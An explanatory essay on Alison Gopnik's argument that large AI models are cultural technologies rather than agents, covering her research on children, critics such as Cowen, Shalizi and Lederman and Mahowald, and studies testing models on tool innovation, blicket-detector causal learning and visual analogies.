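# Alison Gopnik on large AI models as cultural technologies

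## Gopnik's research on children and how it led her to AI

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that large AI models are what she calls cultural technologies, not intelligent agents. Cultural technologies are tools such as writing, print, libraries and internet search, which change how people pass knowledge to one another. A large model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of human-made text, images or video to predict and generate more of it. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are the main kind. An agent, in Gopnik's sense, perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world from evidence, and forms new goals. Her critics disagree with her about whether the models can discover anything new and whether they act as agents. The question of agency is relevant to her doubts about an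 AI takeover.

Gopnik came to AI from the study of small children. In the 1980s she helped found research on "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have wants and beliefs. According to a biography published with *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024), her invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, she was also one of the originators of the "theory theory" of child development, explained in the next pages. Her books include *The Scientist in the Crib*, *The Philosophical Baby* and *The Gardener and the Carpenter*.

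For about ten years she also wrote a column, "Mind & Matter", for *The Wall Street Journal*. The first, in March 2013, was "Why Are Our Kids Useless? Because We're Smart". The archive on her website, *The Wall Street Journal Columns*, lists about 120 pieces up to July 2022. An early one, from January 2015, is titled "What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer".

### Children as scientists

In her research, Gopnik asks an old philosophical question, how children come to know about people, animals and clocks from light falling on their retinas and air moving against their eardrums. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, she described two traditional answers. Nativists, from Plato to Noam Chomsky, hold that the structure of this knowledge is inborn. Empiricists hold that what looks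 like abstract knowledge is only statistics over a great deal of data, and she put deep learning, the method behind large models, in that tradition. She thinks neither answer fits real children, because even babies have abstract, coherent ideas about the world, and those ideas change with experience. Like the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, she concludes that children construct their knowledge.

According to the theory theory, children construct something like a scientific theory, a set of ideas about causes and effects from which they can predict things they have never seen. Causes matter because people cannot work out what to do from a correlation alone. A falling barometer goes with rain, but pushing the needle down will not make it rain. Finding out what causes what usually requires intervening and watching the result. Gopnik and her colleagues represent children's theories as causal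 Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each effect given its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the formalism. Gopnik was working with it by 2002, according to her *Theoretical and Review Papers*, and a long statement of the approach appeared in *Psychological Review* in 2004.

Revising a theory then means applying Bayes' rule, or something close to it. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies a learner's earlier odds for a hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose an adult gives odds of 99 to 1 that a toy works in the usual way, and a child gives only 3 to 1. Both then see something ten times more likely if the toy works in an unusual way. The adult's odds fall to about 10 to 1, still in favour of the usual way, while the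 child's fall to 3 to 10, in favour of the unusual way. Neither has reasoned badly, and Gopnik made the same point to Cowen about scientists. She said that someone with long experience ought to demand a lot of evidence before giving up a well-confirmed belief, and will therefore be worse at problems with unusual answers.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with simple machines, such as a box that lights up when some blocks touch it but not others. In Mindscape's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a March 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Gopnik reported that 18-month-olds who see one block work eight times in ten and another four times in ten will pick the first. Children's theories of other people also change. Between one and two, they start to learn that others may want different things than they do, and between three and six, that others may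 believe different things.

Children also produce much of their own evidence. Gopnik has a video of her son at age two with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs, lifts and turns things over, and eats very little. She considers this experimentation, and told Cowen that scientists do more of it than they admit in their grant applications.

Gopnik concedes that her account has gaps. In experiments, children often reach the conclusions that follow from Bayes' rule, but how they do it is still largely conjecture. Checking every possible hypothesis against the data would take far too long for any brain or computer, so children must search the possibilities in some faster way. She guesses that choosing their own experiments helps, but nobody has a good account of how a child, or a scientist, decides which experiment to try.

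### Exploration and exploitation

Part of her answer to the search problem comes from computer science, where exploitation means using what one already knows to get results, and exploration means trying things to learn how the world works, whether or not that gets results. Time and attention spent on one can't be spent on the other.

Programmers manage this trade-off with a technique called simulated annealing, named after the way a smith heats metal and lets it cool. The program starts from some solution to a problem and tries a random change. It keeps any change that improves the solution. If a change makes the solution worse by an amount Δ, the program still keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the "temperature". With Δ at 1 and T at 10, it accepts the worse solution about nine times in ten; with T at 0.1, about once in 22,000. A hot search therefore ranges widely over the possible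 solutions, while a cold one only makes small improvements near where it already is. A search that starts hot and cools slowly is less likely than one that is cold from the start to get stuck on a mediocre solution whose neighbours are all worse.

In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik (2019) called childhood "evolution's way of doing simulated annealing". Four-year-olds are noisy, impulsive and easily distracted, which makes them bad at getting things done but good at gathering data. Adults can plan and concentrate, which suits them to the narrower, "cool" stage of the search. Her lab's experiments partly support this. Adults more easily found the right explanation when it was obvious, but four-year-olds did better than undergraduates when it was unlikely. On physical problems, flexibility drops around school age and again in adolescence, while on social problems it peaks in adolescence.

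Biology gives the idea some support. A young brain forms a great many connections, then strengthens some and prunes the rest. By Gopnik's figures, the brain uses about 20 percent of an adult's calories and more than 60 percent of a four-year-old's, so young children depend on others for food. Across many species, a long childhood goes with a capacity to learn. Young crows may need care for a year or two, while chickens mature within weeks and learn little. Octopuses are an exception, since they are clever but have short lives and hardly any childhood. In a 2021 column, Gopnik suggested that their semi-independent arms explore and the head takes over when the animal needs to act.

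The comparison with annealing is inexact. In the discussion after the 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that annealing programs typically raise the temperature again after lowering it, and Neil Gershenfeld said that newer algorithms have a better way of moving from wide to narrow search. Gopnik said that programmers have no general theory of how to set the cooling. The experiments with unlikely explanations do not depend on the analogy and are better evidence. But they do not show that children are more creative overall than adults, because creative work also requires picking out the good ideas, and Gopnik credits children much more with producing ideas than with choosing among them.

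This trade-off is Gopnik's main reason for doubting that there is a single general intelligence. If the traits that make someone a good explorer also make them a poor planner, no single scale can rank a four-year-old against a 35-year-old. In *Transmission Versus Truth*, a lecture for the Santa Fe Institute, Gopnik (2025) added a further capacity, which she associates with old age: caring for others and passing on culture. She considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people in all abilities, a goal based on a folk notion of intelligence.

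Cowen was not persuaded by Gopnik's trade-off between exploring and exploiting. He pointed out that openness to experience, a personality trait, correlates with higher IQ, whereas the trade-off might lead one to expect the reverse. Gopnik replied that describing people by such traits treats loose descriptions as real things, but this does not explain the correlation. It seems quite possible that exploring and exploiting conflict over one person's life while abilities are still positively correlated among people of the same age. The trade-off also does not set an obvious limit on machines. In Gopnik's own example of bees, scouts explore while workers exploit, which suggests that a group of AI systems could also divide the work.

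### Imitation and innovation

Children don't have to discover everything on their own. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the build-up of knowledge and skills over generations, distinguish imitation from innovation. Imitation means taking over and adapting knowledge or skills that others already have. Innovation means producing new knowledge or skills, which in Gopnik's account requires contact with a changing world. A culture needs both, because without innovation it would never get beyond what earlier generations knew, and without imitation each generation would have to start again from nothing.

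In an October 2020 column, Gopnik described a study of how people combine copying and innovation. Elena Miu and Luke Rendell, biologists at the University of St Andrews, and their colleagues studied 19 public programming contests that the company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Nearly 2,000 people submitted more than 45,000 entries, and everyone could see everyone else's code and scores. Some contestants nearly always copied the leading entry with tiny changes, and some ignored the existing entries and tried something different. Those who switched between copying and innovating were by far the most likely to score highly. About 75 percent of entries were small changes to somebody else's solution. Entries that departed further from existing solutions mostly failed, but the few that succeeded brought much larger gains, and other contestants then refined them.

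The participants were adults, so the contests support the claim that progress needs both activities, but not Gopnik's further claim that children and adolescents specialise in innovation. The contests also show that the two activities overlap, because a small improvement to borrowed code adapts what others know while producing code that nobody had written before.

Children seem to weigh case by case whether to copy an adult or explore for themselves. Gopnik told Carroll about an experiment in which an adult demonstrated a toy. When the adult said she would show how it worked, children tended to copy everything she did. When she said she did not know how it worked, they were much more likely to explore it on their own.

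### How a language model learns

In the 1950 paper that introduced his test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing also suggested building a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's. Gopnik has often quoted the passage, and the revival of machine learning gave it a practical use. In *Making AI More Human* (2017), she compared bottom-up systems, which extract patterns from very many examples, with top-down systems, which begin with hypotheses and can learn from a few. She wrote that children somehow combine the strengths of both. Her lab later joined Machine Common Sense, a programme that tries to give AI systems some of the everyday learning abilities of young children.

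Language models took the bottom-up approach on an enormous scale. In the first stage of training, the model receives the opening of a text that a person wrote and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After billions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It picks up a good deal of grammar, facts and common patterns of argument because they all help it predict the next word.

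After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore ask people to compare or rate its answers, and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In her conversation with Cowen, Gopnik objected that neither stage of training aims at truth, because the first rewards resemblance to what people have written and the second rewards what people like. She is right about what each stage directly rewards, but both still reward truth indirectly, since much human writing is accurate and raters can mark down errors they notice. Developers have also added separate training on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the answer.

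Gopnik illustrated the difference in *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column she wrote in late 2022 for the Association for Psychological Science as its president. A colleague's four-year-old saw the clock high on Berkeley's bell tower and decided that people had put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, answered that the clock was there to tell the time. One boy and one early model prove little, but the story shows what she means by innovation, which is an unexpected but sensible answer from someone trying to understand what he sees.

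### Her statements on AI, 2017 to 2026

- June 2017: in *Scientific American*, Gopnik wrote that even the most powerful computers could not learn as well as a five-year-old, and told readers not to expect a "technological golem", after the clay creature of Jewish legend.
- July 2022: a Google engineer had just declared the company's language model LaMDA sentient. In *The Wall Street Journal* Gopnik called such models cultural technologies, and called worries about malign superintelligent agents overblown at the least.
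- Late 2022: the column in the *APS Observer* repeated the argument and questioned whether AGI should be the ambition at all.
- October 2023: with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy she published a paper comparing children with large models. Gopnik's *AI Papers* files it under what language models cannot do "(yet)".
- March 2025: an essay in *Science*, with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, described large models as cultural and social technologies. Shalizi, writing under his initials as CRS (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, credited the central idea to her and called it "Gopnikism".
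- March 2026: at a talk in Los Angeles, which the John Templeton Foundation reported, she was asked what would change her mind. She named a system that could explore the external world by itself and revise what it thought as a result.
- April 2026: UC Berkeley News (2026) released a lecture from the previous November, in which she argued that a system with human-like intelligence would have to develop over time in the care of others.
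- July 2026: Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, an essay for a Microsoft AI publication, used the stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child to explain what she thought AI still could not do.

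## The argument that large models are cultural technologies

In a 2023 paper, Gopnik, Yiu and Kosoy compared large models with writing, print and libraries. In a 2025 essay in *Science*, Gopnik and her co-authors added markets, bureaucracies and elections to the comparison.

### Transmission and truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik distinguish passing on what people already know from finding out what is true. Finding out takes a truth-seeking process, such as perception or experiment, in which the learner tests results against the world and revises them when they fail. Someone looking round a room receives a pattern of light that many arrangements of furniture could have produced. The brain has to work back from the light to the furniture, a task psychologists call an inverse problem. If it gets the answer wrong, the person bumps into a chair and corrects the mistake.

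Transmission includes no such test. A scribe who copies a map perfectly also copies its errors. In *What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (2025), a podcast interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, Gopnik imagined someone asking whether she or the Berkeley library knows more. The library holds far more knowledge than she could ever learn, but she said it is not the sort of thing that knows. She does know things, sometimes because she has looked them up there. In her view, people who treat a large model as an intelligent agent make a category mistake, which means they put it in the wrong class of things. She includes models that work with images, because they learn from pictures that people made and put online and do not look at the world themselves.

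The 2023 paper also rejects the word "hallucination" for a model's confident false statements. A person hallucinates when their senses, which normally distinguish what is there from what is not, fail to do so. A language model that invents a book title has not failed in this way, because it produces both real and invented titles by continuing the text plausibly.

The mathematics of training supports this. As Shalizi noted in his April 2025 post on Gopnikism, a model scores best when it reproduces the frequencies in its training texts. Suppose 60 percent of the texts that mention a battle put it in one year and 40 percent in another. If the model gives the more common year probability p, its average score is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p). Whichever year is correct, this score is −0.98 when p is 0.9 and peaks at −0.67 when p is 0.6.

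Real models can do better than this example suggests, because the surrounding text often shows whether a careful historian or a careless one is writing. The reasoning also has a gap, because a system can acquire abilities that its training does not directly reward. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced animals that can tell food from poison. A scoring rule that does not measure truth is a good reason to expect errors, but it does not prove that a trained model cannot tell true statements from false ones.

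### From libraries to markets

All technologies are cultural in a loose sense, because people pass them on to one another. Shalizi reserves the term "cultural technology" for those that change how people pass culture on, as printing and sound recording did. The term does not indicate how important a technology is. Steam power transformed societies but is not a cultural technology in this sense, and Wikipedia is one even if its effects turn out to be limited. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), complained that people hear the term as a put-down. He cited a remark by the computer scientist Christopher Manning that humans are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos and owe most of their extra power to language.

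In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also compared models with social technologies, arrangements that condense and reorganize information so that many people can coordinate. Henry Farrell is a political scientist and James Evans a sociologist, and the essay draws on older work about institutions, above all by Herbert Simon, who studied both organizations and AI. In January 1956 Simon and Allen Newell had a program for proving theorems but no computer to run it on. Simon gave cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, each of whom carried out one subroutine or managed part of the memory, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi, who retells the story, thinks an organization and a computer program can do the same kind of work.

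A market price illustrates the comparison with models. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarizes economic conditions too complicated for anyone to survey. When a drought pushes up the price of flour, a baker who has never heard of the drought can still decide to buy less. But a rail strike or a competitor's huge order could have caused the same rise, and nobody can identify the cause from the price alone. Farrell and colleagues call such a summary lossy, meaning that it leaves out detail that cannot be recovered from it.

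A model relates to its texts in a similar way. If 600 of every 1,000 cover letters in the training data begin "I am writing to apply", training will push the model to give that opening a probability of about 0.6 in similar contexts. This is useful to an applicant who wants a conventional letter. The figure does not include who wrote those letters, whether they got the jobs, or why the other 400 began differently. Shalizi adds that information is also lost because most prompts never occurred in the training data, so the model has to treat each new one as similar to others that did, ignoring some of the differences. The essay borrows the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of models to JPEGs, picture files that save space by discarding fine detail.

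The comparison with markets is limited because prices move with every trade and people who misjudge them lose money, which gives a market a link to the world that a model's original training lacks. A price can also contain information that no single trader had. Farrell and colleagues accept this, writing that such summaries "both depend on and go beyond" what individuals know. That makes the market a riskier comparison for Gopnik than the library. Everything in a library came from some author, but if models resemble markets, they might produce knowledge that none of their sources contained. Farrell and colleagues even suggest using models to find patterns across human culture that no person could see.

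The essay's example of a social relationship is someone asking a chatbot for help with a cover letter. In its account, that person is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi gives a similar example from programming, in which a request for code connects the user with people who once answered questions on the website Stack Overflow. These connections are literal, since researchers with access to a model and its training data can use influence functions, a statistical method, to estimate how much each document contributed to an answer.

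### Stone soup

Gopnik also makes the argument with a folk tale, which she told in full to Eagleman. Visitors come to a village where people say they have no food to spare, and offer to make soup from stones. As the pot heats up, they remark that an onion and a carrot would improve the soup, and a villager finds some. The villagers go on to add barley and buttermilk, and then a chicken. In the end everyone marvels at the wonderful soup the visitors made from stones.

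In Gopnik's modern version of the stone soup story, the visitors are technology companies that promise to make artificial general intelligence from a few algorithms. The stones are the algorithms, including gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps during training, and the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The villagers are computer users, and their food is the texts and pictures they have put on the internet, then ratings of the model's answers (some from very poorly paid workers in Kenya), and finally the effort they put into wording their prompts. Gopnik means the story to debunk the companies' claim, but she also likes the soup, which is richer than anything one villager could have cooked.

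The stone soup story understates how much the algorithms contribute. Stones add nothing to a soup, but the algorithm affects how well a model writes, since earlier kinds of language model produced much clumsier writing from the same internet texts. The story also fits poorly with newer training on mathematics and programming, in which people still provide the problems and the software that checks the answers, but the solutions come from the model's own attempts.

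### Why people see agents, and what scaling would change

Gopnik and her colleagues argue that many people mistake models for agents because large social systems are hard to think about, so people turn them into characters. People talk about what the market wants, and the law treats companies as persons in some respects. Stories have always passed on information through invented agents, and the essay calls chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

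Farrell's August 2025 survey of the debate, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, added a psychological explanation for why people see models as agents. The anthropologist Scott Atran argues that people evolved to detect predators and other agents quickly, and therefore see faces in clouds and intentions in machines. Dan Sperber, another anthropologist, points out that from birth, people expect speech to be relevant to them. Until recently, nearly everything they heard or read came from somebody with something to communicate. Gopnik finds an ancient version of this concern in Socrates, who feared that readers would treat a book as a person even though, unlike a chatbot, it could not answer their questions.

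This explains how people could mistake chatbots for agents, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. A tendency to see agents quickly makes people react to real predators as well as to shadows, and they would have the same impression of a machine that really was an agent.

The essay also rejects the idea that scaling, which means using the same designs with more data and computing power, will soon produce AGI agents. It describes a model as an estimate of which words, images or sounds go together. On that view, scaling improves the estimate, but the system still generates samples from it, without any conception of truth or falsity or an agent's ability to act on the world and revise its beliefs in response. Gopnik went further in the Eagleman interview, guessing that language models were approaching the limits of what they could do. The models' rapid improvement since then counts against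 her guess but not against the essay's claim, because even a much better summary of human writing would not be an agent.

Farrell and colleagues accept that machines could in principle be agents. They note that some robotic systems try to find out about the world for themselves, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not succeed, since human brains do. In March 2025 they judged that all such systems were still far from human abilities. They thought that how much to worry about future agents was open to debate, but was a separate question from the effects of large models.

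That separation is less clear than it sounds, because developers can change a model's training or connect it to other software, as well as make it bigger. The essay mentions "chain of thought" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but only to point out that they regularly start from a conversation with a human user. This is true but has no bearing on what the model does between the question and the answer.

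### Whether the label rules out agency

The phrase "cultural technology" can describe where a model's knowledge comes from, how people use the model, or what the model cannot do. Most of the essay's examples concern the first two. Gopnik's conclusion that models are not agents is about their abilities, and it does not follow from where their knowledge comes from or how people use them.

Gopnik largely agrees with Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, that the great human advantage is learning from others. She likes to illustrate this with a grandmother who passes on what she has learned in a long life. Much of what the grandmother knows came from other people, and her family uses her as a source of information, but she is still an agent. Similarly, a professional paid to write a job applicant's cover letter would have learned the form from earlier letters and would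 connect the applicant with the people who wrote them, much as a chatbot does.

Gopnik can reply that the grandmother, besides learning from others, can test what she hears and change her mind, and that without people who do this there would be nothing worth passing on. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a model's dependence on human culture no longer shows that it is not an agent, since people depend on culture too. The argument now depends on whether the model lacks the other abilities, and settling that requires evidence about models, which a comparison with libraries cannot supply.

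Shalizi argues most directly that the models lack goals. In his account, a prompt selects a conditional probability distribution over the text likely to follow those particular words. An instruction to "be an agent" therefore produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, just as a request for a sonnet produces a sonnet. He thinks the models do not have goals even in the way a thermostat does. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference, and he sees nothing equivalent in a language model.

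This is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's description of its desires, but it doesn't prove that models lack goals. A person's answers also have a probability distribution that depends on the question, and describing that distribution would not settle whether the person has beliefs. The issue is what happens inside the system to produce the probabilities. Shalizi also concedes in a footnote that training on human ratings steers a model toward a different distribution from that of the original texts. The more developers reward results, the less a model's output can be explained as a sample of what people would have written.

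Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call Gopnik's view "bibliotechnism" and begin by defending it with an argument about meaning. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even though the copier has no thoughts about him, because the biographer was writing about him. New sentences can get their meaning in a similar way. If a program takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth in 1564 and replaces his name with Barack Obama's, the result is false and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful because people supplied both the name and the grammar. A model can therefore write new, meaningful text without intending to communicate anything.

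Lederman and Mahowald see a harder problem when a model invents a name for something it has created. If it writes a small program, calls it "Brindle" and keeps using the name correctly, the reference cannot come from the training texts, because no earlier writer used "Brindle" for that program. The simplest explanation may be that the model has beliefs about the program and intends to refer to it. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a thing has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are evidence of a limited kind of agency. People who reject interpretationism need not agree, and even those who accept it could deny that such a model is an agent in Gopnik's more demanding sense, which includes learning from a changing world and forming new goals.

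In his survey, Farrell describes four ways of understanding models as cultural technologies, and only the one he calls Gopnikism puts much weight on their inability to discover things. Leif Weatherby, who treats language as a system that works largely independently of the world and of speakers' intentions, draws no sharp line between discovery and transmission. Interactionists such as Sperber are more interested in how people respond to what the models write.

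The remaining approach, from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, treats a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrate this with the game of 20 Questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a model need not have settled on one and can give answers that fit many objects until the questions leave few possibilities. In the same way, it can play a helpful assistant or a rogue machine from science fiction without being either. Farrell grants that this approach does more than the others to connect the cultural side of the models with their agent-like side. But if a model playing an assistant can send messages or move money, those actions have real consequences whether or not it has a self behind the role.

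Farrell and Shalizi took the idea further, without Gopnik, in *AI as Social Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but most of the essay is about how AI interacts with existing institutions. Their main concept is the coarse-graining, a simplified picture of something complicated that keeps what seem to be its important features. For example, grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good wheat with poorer wheat until the whole batch just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar fights over what AI summaries leave out.

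They also argue that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare cases, sometimes with no warning that a case is rare. A human official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink what the rule is for, but an automated system may just apply its existing categories. They give the example of the US armed services, whose branches use different terms for the same things. Language models translate well between these vocabularies, but some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches work, and a smooth translation may hide them.

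However, lossiness cannot distinguish models from agents. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that no organism can take in its surroundings in full detail. They describe macaques that use signals of submission to keep track of who would beat whom in a fight, rather than remembering every encounter. This is a coarse-graining, and macaques are agents by Gopnik's definition. The 2026 essay also says that the summaries would still be lossy if something close to AGI produced them. Its account of AI in institutions could therefore hold even if models became agents.

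Farrell and Shalizi argue separately that language models are not agents because they are not optimizers. A training program adjusts a model's parameters towards a target, but Farrell and Shalizi deny that the finished model pursues a target of its own. They add that models tend to become less coherent the longer they reason. If so, models would be unreliable at long tasks, but people can be unreliable too and still be agents.

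Evans, their co-author on the *Science* essay, now describes AI as both a technology and an actor. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still call AI a cultural and social technology and deny that humanlike minds are the best model for it. But they also call it "a new actor" in culture and write about AI agents that publish, persuade and recommend.

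## Whether large models can discover anything new

Gopnik and her students have mostly studied models' abilities by testing whether they can innovate. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes imitation as filling in between things people already know, and the more striking kinds of innovation as going beyond them. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, but that idea is only slightly new. To test for larger innovations, the researchers used problems about tools and an unfamiliar machine.

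### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In the tool study, participants had to solve problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most like a compass, but the teapot is the right answer because its round bottom can be traced. A separate part of the study asked which of the same objects "goes best" with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. They asked the models each question six times, once for each order of the three options, because the order affected the answers.

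| | Goes best with the usual tool | Works in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score about 33 percent. The weakest model, text-davinci-003, did far worse than that on the second question, most likely because the ruler's association with compasses led it to the wrong object. GPT-4 came within ten points of the children. OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart, so it is hard to treat the scores as a fixed limit on what a model can learn from text.

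Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) toned down their conclusion slightly as the models improved. Their May preprint of *Imitation versus Innovation*, written before they added GPT-4, called the models "much less capable" than people at finding a new tool. By October they had changed this to "less capable". Yiu was blunter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, where she said that AI can pass on what people already know but "is not an innovator".

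The test is also an imperfect measure of innovation. Participants only had to recognise a good substitute rather than think of one, because making tools from scratch is difficult for young children. People have also surely written about tracing round a cup or a plate, so a model might get a perfect score by drawing on its training texts.

### The blicket detector

Gopnik's other test avoids that problem by using a machine nobody has written about. The machine, called a blicket detector, is the box that lights up for some blocks, given the invented name "blickets", and not for others. Under an "or" rule, any blicket turns the machine on, while an "and" rule requires a combination. A child has to find out which blocks are blickets and which rule applies. Four-year-olds who played freely with a virtual version worked this out from a handful of observations and turned the machine on.

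In the 2023 paper, the researchers told models including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA what the children had tried and what had happened, then asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did no experiments themselves, and they failed to work out the rules. Some cited Gopnik's own blicket papers for their answers. Yiu and colleagues said they wanted to learn which abilities can come from text and images alone and which require someone to go out and look at the world, rather than to set a "gotcha" test of whether models are intelligent.

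Working from somebody else's experiments is a handicap, at least for people. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik co-authored, one group of adults could test four objects in any combination, and a second group watched their tests. Under the "and" rule, 69 percent of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but then saw the results of other people's tests, and only 12 percent of them succeeded.

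Letting the models experiment did not help much at first. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game in which a model could put objects on the machine or take them off. With eight objects, there are 256 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so there are 512 hypotheses. A good experimenter chooses tests that eliminate as many of these as possible. A simple program that calculated the most informative test solved the problem every time, but the models wasted moves, and some sometimes explored less efficiently than a program acting at random.

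Most of the models still made mistakes when the researchers gave them the program's well-chosen observations, and the models also had more trouble with "and" rules than with "or" rules. Adults also tend to assume an "or" rule, while four-year-olds readily accept an "and" rule if the evidence supports one. The models therefore shared the bias of the adults who wrote most of their training data, which fits Gopnik's description of them as imitators.

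Newer models have largely overcome this. In the study by Samiei and colleagues, GPT-5 ran its own tests and found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 "and" trials and all 24 "or" trials. Adults did so in 34 of 51 "and" trials and 48 of 51 "or" trials. In successful "and" trials, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests and people averaged 11.2. Samiei and colleagues note that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" human participants, but they chose that group from people who had answered everything correctly, so no model could have beaten it. Weaker models were still far behind. For example, deepseek-chat solved only one of 24 "and" trials.

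In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the company Amigo AI. The model made no mistakes on the standard rules, so they made the task harder by changing the rule partway through, without having told the model that this could happen. Two objects together activated the machine three times, and after that only a different object did. In 81 of 110 runs the model kept testing long enough to see evidence of the change, and in 79 of those it found the new rule. It did less well when the new rule required three objects together (about 80 percent) or when the machine worked only 70 percent of the time (about three-quarters). The model found the new rule in those 79 runs without the software that Alderete and colleagues were testing, which is meant to help models revise their assumptions. This suggests that current AI agents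 can already do so, at least in simple cases, although Alderete and colleagues describe them as lacking that ability.

Some newer models may have practised on blicket puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public collection of tasks for training models, includes them, so the machine is no longer as unfamiliar as Gopnik intended. But practice can only teach a model how to approach the task. The model still has to test the objects to find out which are blickets this time, much as a chemistry student uses a procedure learned from a teacher to test an unknown sample.

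### Analogies in pictures

The models have done worse with pictures. Gopnik and her co-authors presented KiVA, a set of visual puzzles, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Each puzzle shows an object changing in colour, size, number or orientation. The participant says what kind of change it was and exactly how the object changed, then picks the picture that shows the same change in a new object. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged 3 to 5, 250 adults and four models. The best model, OpenAI's o1, handled colour and size well but did worse than the children on number and reflection. Models often described a change correctly and then chose the wrong picture.

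*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a later test on 700 of the puzzles. On the final step, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87 percent, GPT-4o 55 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 39 percent, while guessing would get about 33. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never failed a standard blicket problem, was therefore barely better than chance at a puzzle for three-year-olds. But 81 percent of the time it specified how the object had changed, so it probably had trouble comparing pictures, not grasping the idea of an analogy.

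Longer puzzles seem to be harder still. In *VisAnalog* (2026), which uses natural images, OpenAI's o3 scored 77 percent on one-step problems but only 31 percent on four-step ones, while a small sample of people stayed at 90 percent or above. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest current ones would do.

### Cowen's challenge

In October 2025, on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen objected that Gopnik's essay in *Science* had not considered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He said that they could prove some theorems, and that AI made discoveries almost every day, often minor ones, that had not been on the internet. Gopnik replied that the internet contains patterns of reasoning as well as facts. She said a model can pick up the steps people took to solve mathematical problems and reproduce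 them elsewhere, like a child who has learned the formula for multiplication.

Cowen said that models already outperformed good lawyers on typical questions and would beat him in an economics test. Gopnik replied with her comparison to the Berkeley library. Cowen then said that if he made up an economics problem that nobody had seen, a model would usually solve it better than most economists. Gopnik asked whether the model would have a new insight about economics or just use the apparatus that economists already had.

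The library comparison is a good reply about exams, since their answers are mostly written down somewhere. It does not work for a problem Cowen has just invented, because no book contains the solution. Gopnik's point about patterns of reasoning is stronger, but it also applies to people. Economists learn their methods from teachers and textbooks, and much of their research applies those methods to new questions, so if a model is only imitating when it does this, much human research is imitation too.

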